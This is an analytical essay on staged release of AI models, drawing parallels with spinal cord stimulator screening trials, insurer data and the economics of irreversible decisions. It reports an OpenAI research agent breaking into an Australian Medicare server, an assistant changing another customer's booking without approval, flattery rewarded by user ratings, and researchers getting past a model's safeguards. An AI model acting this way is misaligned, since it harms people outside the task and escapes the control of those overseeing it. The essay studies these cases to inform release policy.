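**Users' ratings** are the nearest thing to a pain score, and they can cover any kind of use. However, a patient is the best judge of their own pain, while someone who asks for legal advice often can't tell whether the answer is right. Ratings can also reward flattery, as they did with the GPT-4o update. And because they come only from users, they can miss harm to other people, such as the recipient of the fraudulent email.

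**Vulnerabilities fixed** would be a suitable measure for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, because outsiders can check repairs, and repairs protect even people who have never used the model. The developer should count repairs rather than discoveries, because finding a flaw without fixing it may make things worse. But a raw count gives a trivial bug the same weight as a serious flaw in a banking system, and it falls when there are fewer flaws left to find. It also omits any attacks that the model makes easier, as well as benefits outside security, such as help with lesson plans.

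Revenue measures very different uses on one scale. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), maritime regulators used company revenues to estimate the benefits of aviation when they worked out how much benefit should justify a given risk of death. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. Measuring benefit by revenue can also count harmful uses as beneficial, since criminals pay for subscriptions.

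The guideline's advice on function suggests a better approach, in which each organisation in a limited preview writes down beforehand what it wants from the model and how much improvement would make the model worth adopting. The developer would then count the share of organisations that reached their own goals. This would give a hospital and a software company equal weight even if they measured improvement in different units. Some organisations would choose easy goals, so an independent reviewer should check the goals before the preview starts. The result would be a reasonable measure of benefit to users, but it would still omit the effects on everyone else.

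### Gains to users and harms to others

If a stimulator relieves pain but causes an infection, the patient can weigh one against the other. When a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the criminal benefits and patients who never consented are harmed. Even honest ratings from the model's users would not include that harm.

One could try to convert every benefit and harm into money and subtract the harms from the benefits. Koessler and colleagues list some of the judgements this requires, including how much to value a human life and how cautious to be when uncertainty is large. They also ask whether anyone can weigh scientific advances against discrimination or disinformation. A total can also hide who gains and who loses. A model that gives a million people £10 each and costs 50 people £100,000 each produces a net gain of £5 million, but the 50 may reasonably feel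 that this does not justify their losses.

A model's harms are also harder to measure than its benefits. Suppose a developer estimates the benefits at £2 billion, give or take 10 percent, and the expected harms at anywhere from £10 million to £10 billion. The net result could be anything from a gain of about £2 billion to a loss of about £8 billion, and measuring the benefits more precisely would hardly narrow that range. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from and experts have a poor understanding of why these systems fail.

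### Ways to combine outcomes

A gate can require a system to pass on every measure. The FDA's guidance on studies with several outcomes gives the example of migraine drugs, which may have to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea, because relieving only one would leave the patient unwell.

Requiring success on every outcome makes good candidates fail more often. If a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent outcomes, it has only a 64 percent chance of detecting both. If a good system has a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten independent measures, it has only a 35 percent chance of passing all ten (0.9¹⁰). To have a 90 percent chance of passing all ten, it would need about a 99 percent chance of passing each one. The drop is smaller when the measures overlap, because a system that passes one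 is then likely to pass the others.

The gate would still pass some bad systems, which makes it harder to accept that it fails so many good ones. Suppose a system has one serious fault that only one of the ten measures can detect, and that measure detects it half the time. The system would pass all ten measures 19 percent of the time, so the gate would stop 81 percent of these faulty systems, but it would also stop 65 percent of the good ones. Developers would press for repeat tests, which would let more of both through. Improving the one measure that can detect the fault would help more than adding an eleventh.

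A gate that accepts success on any one measure has the opposite problem. The FDA calculates that a useless drug with a 2.5 percent chance of looking effective on each of ten independent outcomes has about a 22 percent chance of looking effective on at least one. The SCS guideline's exceptions carry a little of this risk, because a patient can pass on pain, function or reduced opioid use. That is a reason to apply the exceptions sparingly and to choose the relevant one before the trial.

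A weighted score avoids both extremes by letting strength on one measure make up for weakness on another. But some weaknesses should not be offset this way. Suppose usefulness counts for 70 percent of a model's score and resistance to misuse for 30 percent. A model with 95 for usefulness and 30 for resistance gets 75.5, while a more balanced model with 70 and 85 gets 74.5. If the pass mark is 75, only the first model passes, even though it is easier to misuse.

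In medicine, too, a total can hide its parts. Wiśniewski, Szczupak and colleagues (2026), in *The Spinal Cord Stimulation Trial Success Score (STSS)*, propose a 12-point score for describing candidates before a screening trial, based on factors such as diagnosis, psychological state and smoking. They warn that the total can conceal a single severe problem, and for now prefer that doctors use the score as a checklist. In heart research, a drug may succeed on a combined count of deaths and hospital stays. John Lawrence, an FDA statistician, explains on the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that it may then be unclear whether the drug affected both or only one.

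The third option is to set one benefit threshold on the system's main measure and separate limits on harms. Extra benefit cannot make up for exceeding a harm limit. SCS already works roughly like this, since a patient needs enough pain relief and must also find the stimulation tolerable. This option seems the best of the three for AI because it keeps the main question simple and lets users assess the benefit while someone who represents the wider public sets the limits.

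A critic could object that a rigid limit might block an enormously beneficial system for exceeding it slightly. Koessler and colleagues offer a partial answer: consider benefits when setting a limit, but not when applying it. Society may accept a higher limit for a technology that promises cures than for one that makes video clips, but a developer should not reconsider the limit once it knows its own result. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, though, Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and let numerical risk limits inform release decisions without determining them.

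Limits on separate risks also add up. If a developer sets limits for ten kinds of disaster and allows each a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, it has allowed a total yearly chance of almost 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues cite American rocket launches, where regulators replaced three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast, with one combined limit of 100 in a million. A developer that divides its risks into more categories needs a stricter limit for each to keep the total the same.

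### Rare harms and the rule of three

A limit on harm is useful only if a trial can show whether the system meets it. The 3/*n* formula, applied earlier to Utah's prescribing pilot, shows how large the trial must be when the harm is rare, and it follows from a short calculation. If an event has probability *p* in each use, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the highest *p* that would still produce such a clean record 5 percent of the time:

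(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This result is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It gives an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower or even zero, but the trial alone cannot rule out any rate below it.

| Uses without a harmful event | Upper limit on the rate | Events this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
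| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A preview with 10,000 uses and no serious harm is compatible with 300,000 harmful events in the first billion uses. A chatbot with 500 million weekly users would reach a billion uses within a week if each person used it twice. A harm that occurs less often, once in 100,000 uses, would have a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the preview at all, but would occur about 10,000 times in a billion uses.

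The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every event. If the developer notices only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*. The uses must also be independent, which is unlikely in a small preview. Suppose 20 companies each use the model 500 times, and each company uses it for much the same job every time. If a fault depends on the kind of job, the developer has closer to 20 independent observations than 10,000, and the upper limit is about 14 percent.

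Replaying old conversations, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, gives a much larger sample but is less useful for measuring harms that depend on what a person does with the answer.

### Why misuse breaks the calculation

The rule of three works for events that happen by chance and at a rate that stays the same after the trial, and misuse meets neither condition. In a limited preview, the developer picks users partly because they are trustworthy, so one would expect no attacks even if the safeguards were useless. A hostile user who got in would have good reason to behave until the model was available to everyone. Increasing the preview from 10,000 uses to 10 million would not help if the attackers were still outside it.

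Attackers also choose what to try, and they can try repeatedly. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9 percent of attempts to get dangerous instructions. If each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who makes 5,000 has a more than 99 percent chance. Real attackers can do better because they learn from their failures. Once one finds a method that works, others can copy it, and the success rate may rise from almost zero to almost 100 percent within hours.

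For misuse, a better question is how much skill, time and money an attacker would need. Red teaming can help answer it because the testers are trying to cause the failure. If 20 experts each spend 100 hours attacking a safeguard and none gets through, the developer learns something about how hard it is to break, at least for people with similar skills and methods, but not how many outsiders would make the same effort.

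According to Koessler and colleagues, companies and governments each hold part of the information needed to estimate such risks. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on the number, capabilities and aims of malicious actors. A developer may be able to measure the benefits of a preview on its own, but it would need a government's help to seriously estimate how much misuse will follow a general release.

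## What can be undone after release, and for whom

When a trial is too small to detect a rare harm, it matters a great deal whether anyone can reverse the release once the harm appears. In spinal cord stimulation, the temporary stage leaves a few patients with lasting injuries, and surgeons quite often remove permanent implants, so the two stages differ less in reversibility than their names suggest.

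### Harm from the temporary stage

Doctors can usually treat an infection, but it may delay or end spinal cord stimulation. *Factfinders for patient safety* collects infection rates from screening trials with anchored leads. In an early series of 59 patients, from 1993 to 1997, 11 needed antibiotics and waited longer for the permanent implant. Better technique and dressings reduced the rate to 3 of 40 patients in a later series, and another team reported one infection in 84 patients.

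Bleeding is rarer and more dangerous. Blood can collect next to the spinal cord and press on it, which doctors call an epidural haematoma. *Consenting for Spinal Cord Stimulation* warns that a screening trial can cause one, as an implant can, and advises surgeons to remove the blood within eight hours of the first loss of nerve function. According to the review *Spinal Cord Stimulation*, the bleeding can start when the needle goes in, when the lead moves forward or when the lead comes out. Removing the lead to end a screening trial therefore carries a small risk.

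Estimates of how often SCS injures the spinal cord vary widely. *State of the Art in Neuromodulation or Spinal Cord Stimulation Therapy* puts paralysis at 0.03 percent, while *Spinal Cord Stimulator Explant and Revision Complicated by Syrinx Formation* cites a study that found spinal cord injuries in 2.13 percent of cases. Injury covers more than paralysis, but the seventyfold gap mostly means that the rate is not well known, especially for screening trials alone.

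### Taking out a permanent implant

A patient who dislikes a stimulator can switch it off and leave it in place. Removing it takes another operation, which may be necessary if the patient develops a serious infection. In the Vienna study, surgeons had removed the device from about three in ten patients.

Jones, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Spinal cord stimulation patterns of care, re‐interventions, and costs*, analysed payments by five insurers that cover 76 percent of Australians with private health insurance. Of 4,361 people who received an implant between 2011 and 2022, 1,011 (23.2 percent) had at least one further operation. Half of those 1,011 people had their first further operation within 17 months.

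Readers can easily make too much or too little of the 23.2 percent. The records don't include reasons for the operations, so removing a stimulator counts the same as repairing or upgrading it. About 200 of the 1,011 patients did not have another operation until more than three years after the implant, when some would have needed a new battery anyway. But the data leave out operations that only moved a lead back into place, and the researchers could not follow patients after they changed insurer.

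Many patients had also received their implants too recently to have three years of records. The raw share who had another operation within three years is 18.6 percent, and a standard correction for patients with shorter records raises the estimate to 35 percent. The correction is surprisingly large for the oldest implants, from 2011 to 2014. It raises their share from 29 to 46 percent, even though the data continue for more than seven years after the last of those implants. To explain that increase, a great many patients would have had to leave their insurers, ending their records early. Between a fifth and a third is a safer summary than either 18.6 or 35 percent alone.

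The insurers' association gives a higher figure, 41 percent within three years, according to The Medical Republic's *Spinal cord stimulators under scrutiny*. The association compares this with revision rates of 2.7 percent for hip replacements and 2.4 percent for knees. Insurers have an interest in paying for fewer stimulators, but the gap is very large even allowing for that.

The surgeon Liew (2025) points out in *A stimulating tale about spinal cord implants for managing chronic pain* that about a quarter of the patients, 1,117 people, had no screening trial before the implant. They were about as likely to need another operation as those who had passed a trial. This fits the results of TRIAL-STIM, but these patients were not randomly assigned, and further surgery is only a rough sign of whether a stimulator relieves pain.

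Removing a device does not always undo the harm it caused. *Risk Factors Associated with Spinal Cord Stimulation Failure* describes a patient whose legs were paralysed by an epidural haematoma immediately after the implant operation. Surgeons took the device out within a day, but the records do not show how far the patient recovered.

### Australia's cancelled devices

Australia's medical regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), began reviewing every stimulator on its register in 2022, after a rise in reports about their safety and performance. Researchers had already examined about 520 problems reported to the TGA between 2012 and 2019. They rated 79 percent as severe and another 13 percent as life-threatening, according to Auld, in *Regulation of spinal cord stimulators lags behind the evidence, researcher says*. Five reports concerned deaths, but there was too little information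 to attribute them to the device or the operation. Reports like these show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many problems went unreported.

The same research found that surgeons removed four stimulators for every ten they implanted each year. That ratio compares annual removals with annual implants, so it does not mean that each new patient has a 40 percent chance of having the implant removed.

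By Liew's count, the TGA had cancelled 12 devices by December 2024 and imposed conditions on 84 of the other 91. It cancelled devices in June 2024 because the supplier had not provided enough information to show that they met the required standards, not because it had proved them harmful.

Cancellation mainly affected future supply. The TGA did not recall the devices, and hospitals could still use those in stock if a doctor thought it appropriate. Doctors could also apply to import more for patients who had no suitable alternative. The TGA writes that "no new patients will receive these implants", which cannot be strictly true if hospitals may use their remaining stock.

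The TGA told patients who already had a cancelled device that medical experts did not recommend removing it. It advised them to have regular check-ups and to see a doctor if they were worried. This advice is sensible because removal carries risks, and a patient may be doing well with a device whose supplier sent in poor evidence. But stimulators eventually need replacement parts. The TGA referred doctors to the supplier for questions about parts and advised them to check whether insurers would still pay.

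The Australian Department of Health's *Spinal cord stimulator post-listing review* (February 2026) proposed cutting the insurance benefit for a rechargeable generator from A$23,465 to A$17,283, and for a non-rechargeable one from A$21,660 to A$13,592. The department took the new amounts from those for similar deep brain stimulation generators, so they are not an estimate of what SCS is worth to patients. It considered the effectiveness of SCS compared with standard care uncertain. Its surgical advisers were also concerned about the lack of robust evidence that screening trials work better than going straight to an implant.

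In its *PHA submission on spinal cord stimulator post listing review impact assessment* (2026), Private Healthcare Australia, the insurers' association, called for an end to funding for stimulators to treat chronic pain because there is "no evidence these devices work better than a placebo". This claim goes further than the findings of Cochrane's reviewers, who found a small short-term advantage over placebo but had very little confidence in it. Whatever the government decides about future funding, the stimulators already in patients will stay there unless a surgeon removes them.

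### What an AI developer can take back

An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once, which no implant maker can do. But much of what people have already done with the model remains.

| | Internal use and outside testing | Limited preview | General access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Can end at once | Can end at once | Can end at once, with wide disruption | Cannot end |
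| Text and code that users have saved | Mostly under the developer's control | Partners can agree to delete it | Beyond recall | Beyond recall |
| Abilities copied into other models | Unlikely to spread | Hard to copy unnoticed | Beyond recall once copied | Beyond recall |
| Software that depends on the model | Staff can switch | A few partners need help | Many products stop or change | Keeps working |
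| Users' attachment | Usually slight | Usually slight | Can be strong | Users can keep the model |

Most saved outputs are harmless, but a working attack on a bank's software stays dangerous after the model that wrote it has gone offline. Ordinary code the model wrote also remains, along with any mistakes in it. But software that sends requests to the model while running stops or behaves differently as soon as the developer withdraws the model.

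People can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The original model's developer has no control over the copy. A limited preview offers some protection, because a few known partners would find it hard to send millions of questions unnoticed.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how quickly a developer can end access. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to end access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

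The suspension did not remove anything people had made with the models in the first three days, and it may not have removed any dangerous ability from the world. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other researchers can check it by giving those models the same task.

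Fable came back with an extra classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic could make this repair for every user at once, whereas a surgeon replacing faulty leads has to operate on one patient at a time.

The withdrawal also did some harm, because the organisations with access to Mythos 5 were using it to defend their systems and lost it without warning. The government approved its return to a set of American organisations on 26 June, two weeks later, but foreign partners were still waiting at the end of the month. The more people rely on a model, the more harm its withdrawal does, so a developer may hesitate to withdraw it just when it has become important.

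### GPT-4o and an open-weight model

In August 2025, OpenAI made two releases that differed sharply in what the company could later undo. On 5 August it published the weights of gpt-oss, two language models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Many users objected to losing GPT-4o. Some preferred its writing, while others relied on it for company or emotional support and described the loss as a bereavement. OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

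OpenAI could bring the model back, but it could not undo those users' dependence on it. Patients can similarly lose a working stimulator when an infection forces surgeons to remove it. A week-long preview would not reveal much about attachment, which takes time to form.

As with any open weights, OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss if it later discovered a serious danger, and it acknowledged this before the release. It therefore trained a version to be as capable as possible at hacking and dangerous biology, tested it, and concluded that it did not reach the "High" level in OpenAI's framework. Testing a version deliberately made more dangerous is a good idea when safeguards cannot be added later, but it cannot rule out that someone will find a better way to train the same weights for harm.

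Open weights do protect users from one kind of harm, the sudden loss of a model they rely on. A hospital that builds a tool on gpt-oss does not have to worry that a government order or a new product launch will end its access to the model.

### People who never agreed to take part

A patient agrees to SCS and can turn the device off if they are disappointed with it. Someone who joins an AI preview can stop using the model even more easily, but the model may also affect people who never used it and who have no such choice.

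On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way into Medicare's statistics service, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

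OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw four days later.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident's direct implications were minor but called it "completely unacceptable". His government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents quickly. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a criminal offence for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

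OpenAI was using the agent internally, not in a public preview, and without the usual safeguards of a public model. Internal use has the fewest users of any stage and appears to be the easiest to reverse, yet this agent reached a government computer on the other side of the world. OpenAI could have stopped it at any moment, but a developer has to notice a problem first.

An AI system can also cause small harms to people other than its user. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, discusses an AI assistant that a customer was using to book gym classes. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not reverse the change.

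The number of users in a preview is therefore a poor measure of how many people it exposes to risk. If 20 companies, about as many as had early access to GPT-5.6, each let the model act on the accounts of 50,000 customers, the preview can affect a million people.

A developer cannot ask everyone for consent, but it can keep the model's actions inside the partners' own test systems at first. It can also require a person to approve anything that would be hard to reverse, and commit to telling affected outsiders within a few days of discovering a problem. With these limits, the developer would learn less about how the model behaves in ordinary use, but people outside the preview might reasonably expect it to accept that loss.

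### Harms that depend on how many people use a system

One patient's stimulator has almost no effect on another patient's pain. Researchers can therefore study a hundred patients and expect similar results in thousands more, provided the patients and clinics are alike. With AI, the result for one user can change when many others start using the same system.

In an invented region, 1,000 bookkeepers serve local businesses, which spend £3 million a month on bookkeeping. Each bookkeeper earns £3,000 a month. A new AI system doubles the work a bookkeeper can do. Suppose total spending stays the same and bookkeepers share it in proportion to the work they complete.

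| Share of bookkeepers with the system | Monthly earnings with it | Monthly earnings without it | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| 2% | £5,882 | £2,941 | £3,000 |
| 50% | £4,000 | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| 100% | £3,000 | – | £3,000 |

In a preview with 20 bookkeepers, those 20 earn almost twice as much as before, while each of the others loses about £59 a month, a loss that would be hard to detect. Once every bookkeeper has the system, they all earn what they did at the start, and businesses get twice as much work for the same money. That may be a good outcome overall, but it is not what bookkeepers expected from the preview.

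A comparison group inside the region would not correct the mistake. Bookkeepers with the system earn twice as much as those without it whether 2 or 50 percent of bookkeepers have it, because the users gain work that the comparison group loses. In reality, total spending on bookkeeping might rise as it becomes cheaper, or fall as businesses start doing it themselves. The preview could not show which would happen either.

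Shared failures raise a different difficulty, because a limited preview can't show their full effects. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI systems to schedule their staff, and each hospital has a failure on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals are in trouble on a typical day and their neighbours can help. If all the hospitals depend on one model that fails everywhere at once, all 1,000 are in trouble on the same day, once every 100 days. The average failure rate is 1 percent in both cases. A preview in 20 hospitals might reveal that they fail together, but the other 980 would still be working, so nobody would learn what happens when there is nowhere else to send patients. The June suspension, when every user of Fable lost access at once, was a mild example of a shared failure.

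Attackers also respond to the number of potential victims. Suppose finding a way to hijack an AI assistant takes £100,000 worth of work, and a criminal can make £500 from each company that uses the assistant. With 20 companies in a preview, the attack would earn £10,000, far less than the value of the work required. With 100,000 companies, it would earn £50 million. The assistant is equally easy to attack in both cases, so a preview without attacks may only mean that the assistant was not yet worth attacking.

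### Releasing by region or sector

To measure effects of this kind, a developer has to give access to a large share of some markets and leave others without it. In the bookkeeping example, it could randomly assign regions to have none, half or all of their bookkeepers receive the system. It could then compare bookkeepers without the system in the half-covered regions with those in regions where nobody has it. This would reveal the £1,000 monthly loss to bookkeepers without the system in the half-covered regions, which a comparison within one region would not show.

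The economists Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013) to study a French programme that helped educated young people look for work. Across 235 local areas, they varied the share of eligible job seekers who were offered help. Some of the participants' gains came at the expense of people who did not get the help, and the gains did not last.

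A study like this needs many regions. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to the product, yearly changes in unemployment differ between regions with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With ten regions in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.9 points, no matter how many people lived in each region. To reduce it to 0.25 points, a developer would need about 120 regions in each group. A new technology may also take years to affect jobs, and few developers would hold a product back from half a country for more than a few months.

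Limiting access by region could work for schools or clinics, which mostly serve people nearby, but it suits translators less well because a translator with access in one region competes with translators everywhere. People can also get around regional limits by disguising their location, although a developer can check a customer's location more easily than Anthropic could check nationality.

Releasing a model sector by sector is a weaker way to measure effects on jobs, because law firms and building companies differ in too many other ways. It is more useful for limiting shared failures. Hospitals could adopt a new model while ambulance services kept their old systems, or half the hospitals in each city could switch first. Before the rest switched, the city could turn the model off for an afternoon to see whether everyone coped.

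Neither approach does much to measure how attackers will adapt. Someone who finds a weakness in a model released only in Scotland can exploit it from anywhere, and may prefer to wait until the model reaches more victims.

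## A staged-release rule with a benefit threshold, worked through

A preview may prevent enough harm to be worth running, even though it cannot reveal every harm that follows a wide release. Health economists have worked out when a temporary trial is worthwhile for spinal cord stimulation, where both the trial and the implant cost money.

### When a trial pays for itself

Eldabe and colleagues calculated that TRIAL-STIM patients assigned to screening cost the health service £19,073 each, compared with £17,488 for those who went straight to an implant. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was £1,341, though the confidence interval just includes zero. The screening group also had slightly better quality of life, equivalent to about six extra days in full health per patient. Screening therefore costs £78,895 for each extra year in full health, well above the £20,000 to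 £30,000 that NICE usually accepts.

The break-even point that Duarte and colleagues calculated, 14.4 percent of patients failing, depends on what each failure saves. The health service pays £2,628 to remove the anchored leads but avoids a £17,422 generator and a £3,877 operation. If a share *f* of patients fail, a £2,687 screening trial breaks even when

2,687 = *f* × (17,422 + 3,877 − 2,628)

An earlier analysis with older prices put the break-even failure rate at 20 percent. In TRIAL-STIM, 10.6 percent of patients failed the screening trial, and at that rate screening loses about £700 per patient. If each screening trial cost £4,975, the highest price Duarte and colleagues considered, about 27 percent of patients would have to fail for screening to break even.

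The calculation treats every avoided implant as money saved, even if the implant would have worked. A fuller version has to count turning away a good candidate as a loss. That version can also apply to an AI system.

Suppose there is a chance *p* that releasing a system would turn out well, with a gain *B*. Otherwise it turns out badly, with a loss *L*. Releasing at once has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. A trial costs *c* whatever the result, and the value of trying first is

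*p* × sensitivity × *B* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × *L* − *c*

Subtracting the value of releasing at once shows that trying first is better when

(1 − *p*) × specificity × *L* > *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × *B* + *c*

The left side is the expected loss that the trial prevents by stopping bad systems. The right side is the gains lost when the trial stops good systems, plus the loss from running the trial.

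For example, suppose *p* is 0.9, *B* is 1, *L* is 5, sensitivity is 0.95 and *c* is 0.02. With a specificity of 0.5, the trial prevents an expected loss of 0.25 and gives up 0.065, for a net gain of 0.185. With a specificity of 0.08, as observed in TRIAL-STIM, it prevents an expected loss of only 0.04 and leaves the developer 0.025 worse off. The trial breaks even at a specificity of 0.13.

A developer can also decide not to release the system at all, which has a value of zero here. The next table adds that option and varies the chance of a good outcome and the size of the loss.

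| Situation | Release at once | Never release | Trial with 50% specificity | Trial with 8% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.9, *L* = 5 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.585 | 0.375 |
| *p* = 0.8, *L* = 5 | −0.200 | 0 | 0.240 | −0.180 |
| *p* = 0.9, *L* = 20 | −1.100 | 0 | −0.165 | −1.005 |

In the second row, the weaker trial is slightly better than releasing at once, but not releasing is better still. In the third row, even the stronger trial lets through too many bad systems to justify a release. A developer that compares a trial only with immediate release can therefore choose the trial when not releasing would be better.

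With a loss of 5, the stronger trial is the best of the three options when *p* is between about 73 and 97 percent. The weaker trial is best only between about 83 and 84 percent, where releasing and not releasing are almost equally good.

The formula assumes that a system that fails the trial is never released and that nobody can undo a bad release. If a developer can repair a good system that failed and release it a month later, the loss from wrongly failing it is much less than *B*. If the developer can withdraw a bad system quickly, *L* includes only the harm done before the withdrawal and any that remains afterwards. If that reduced *L* from 5 to 0.5, the stronger trial would prevent a loss of only 0.025 and would no longer be worth running. A trial is therefore much easier to justify before a step like publishing open weights than before a small update to a chatbot.

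### The value of waiting

Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, at first mostly about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth. Henry studied the same problem that year, and all three found that the chance to learn more makes waiting more valuable. Economists call this added value quasi-option value. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, a step that is hard to reverse and a chance to gather new information.

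Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the argument with two periods. Developing the land now brings a known benefit in the first period and either a gain or a loss in the second. By the second period the owner will know which, but can't undo earlier development.

Suppose the later result is a gain of 1 with a probability of 90 percent and a loss of 5 with a probability of 10 percent, and that developing now brings an extra 0.2 today. Developing now is worth 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.9, because the owner can develop in the good case and do nothing in the bad one. An owner who forgets that more information is coming would value waiting at only 0.4 and would go ahead. The difference of 0.5 is the quasi-option value, and developing now is right only if it brings more than that today.

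The trial formula gives the same answer if the test is perfect and *c* is the benefit lost by waiting. Real tests are imperfect, so waiting is worth at most 0.5 with these numbers. Fisher and Hanemann also stress that the original argument never ruled out irreversible steps. Irreversibility lowers the value of a step, but a large enough immediate benefit can outweigh that loss.

The conclusion can change if the information comes only from development. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to learn whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, but the extent depends on how quickly the first few wells show whether there is enough oil.

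AI developers can measure in a laboratory how well a model finds software flaws, but they have to give it to some hospitals to learn whether a hospital's small technical team can use it. A limited preview works well for questions that a few users can answer.

### Gradual adoption and compulsory testing

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may eventually cause a disaster, after which some of the industries using it cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

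In the numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Two decades without one would lower the chance to about 8 percent. Half of the industries that have adopted the technology could not switch back, and the damage in each ranges from one to five times its output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

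The faster technology should be adopted more slowly because its potential damage grows with its abilities. The reverse is true when the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output. Either way, companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that the government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a suitable date.

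The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and different guesses about the danger would change them a great deal. The model also assumes that society learns equally fast no matter how few industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable, since people can notice many kinds of misuse before adoption is widespread. But the assumption leaves out learning from use, which is the main purpose of a preview.

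Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, included testing in their model of AI regulation and found that neither compulsory testing nor official approval was enough to produce the best outcome. Compulsory testing came close when tests were cheap and developers also had to pay for the harm their systems did to others.

The latest version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), reaches a different conclusion. It recommends that a regulator first decide whether a system can go to everyone or only to a limited group, and then use the results from that group to approve or withdraw the system. In the model, this approach produces the best possible outcome. Making developers pay for harm does not, because they are more optimistic than the regulator and underestimate what they will owe. A tax could correct for this only if the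 regulator knew how optimistic each developer was.

This is the closest thing in economics to an argument for a compulsory limited preview, but it assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, that the regulator's view of the risk counts as correct, that everyone can see the test results, and that a test has no fixed cost. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same procedure would keep useful systems from the public.

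The two-stage procedure also needs a reversible first release. If the release were irreversible, the test could not inform a later decision, and the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. Guerreiro and colleagues cite research in which learning through use justifies faster adoption when adoption is reversible, the opposite of Acemoglu and Lensman's advice.

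The regulator in the 2026 model prefers a smaller test than the developer does, because the regulator counts the harm to everyone. But a small test may not reveal anything. In one version of the model's formula, a test with a quarter of the users needed for certainty has only a 50 percent chance of producing any information.

### A cyber-defence model with 50 partners

This case and its numbers are invented, but the rule is complete enough to apply. A developer has a model that is very good at finding and fixing software flaws but could also help attackers. The developer wants to move from a preview with 50 organisations to general access. A hundred organisations have applied for the preview, and a lottery selects the 50 that get the model.

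| Part of the rule | Terms agreed before the preview begins |
|---|---|
| Version | The model with the safeguards planned for general access |
| Benefit measure | Percentage change in the serious flaws each organisation repairs per week, compared with the eight weeks before the preview |
| Comparison group | The 50 applicants that lost the lottery, using the previous model with the same training and support |
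| Benefit threshold | An advantage of 15 percentage points over the comparison group |
| Harm limits | No unauthorised damage to anyone's systems, and no reusable way past the safeguards in 2,000 hours of attacks by outside experts |
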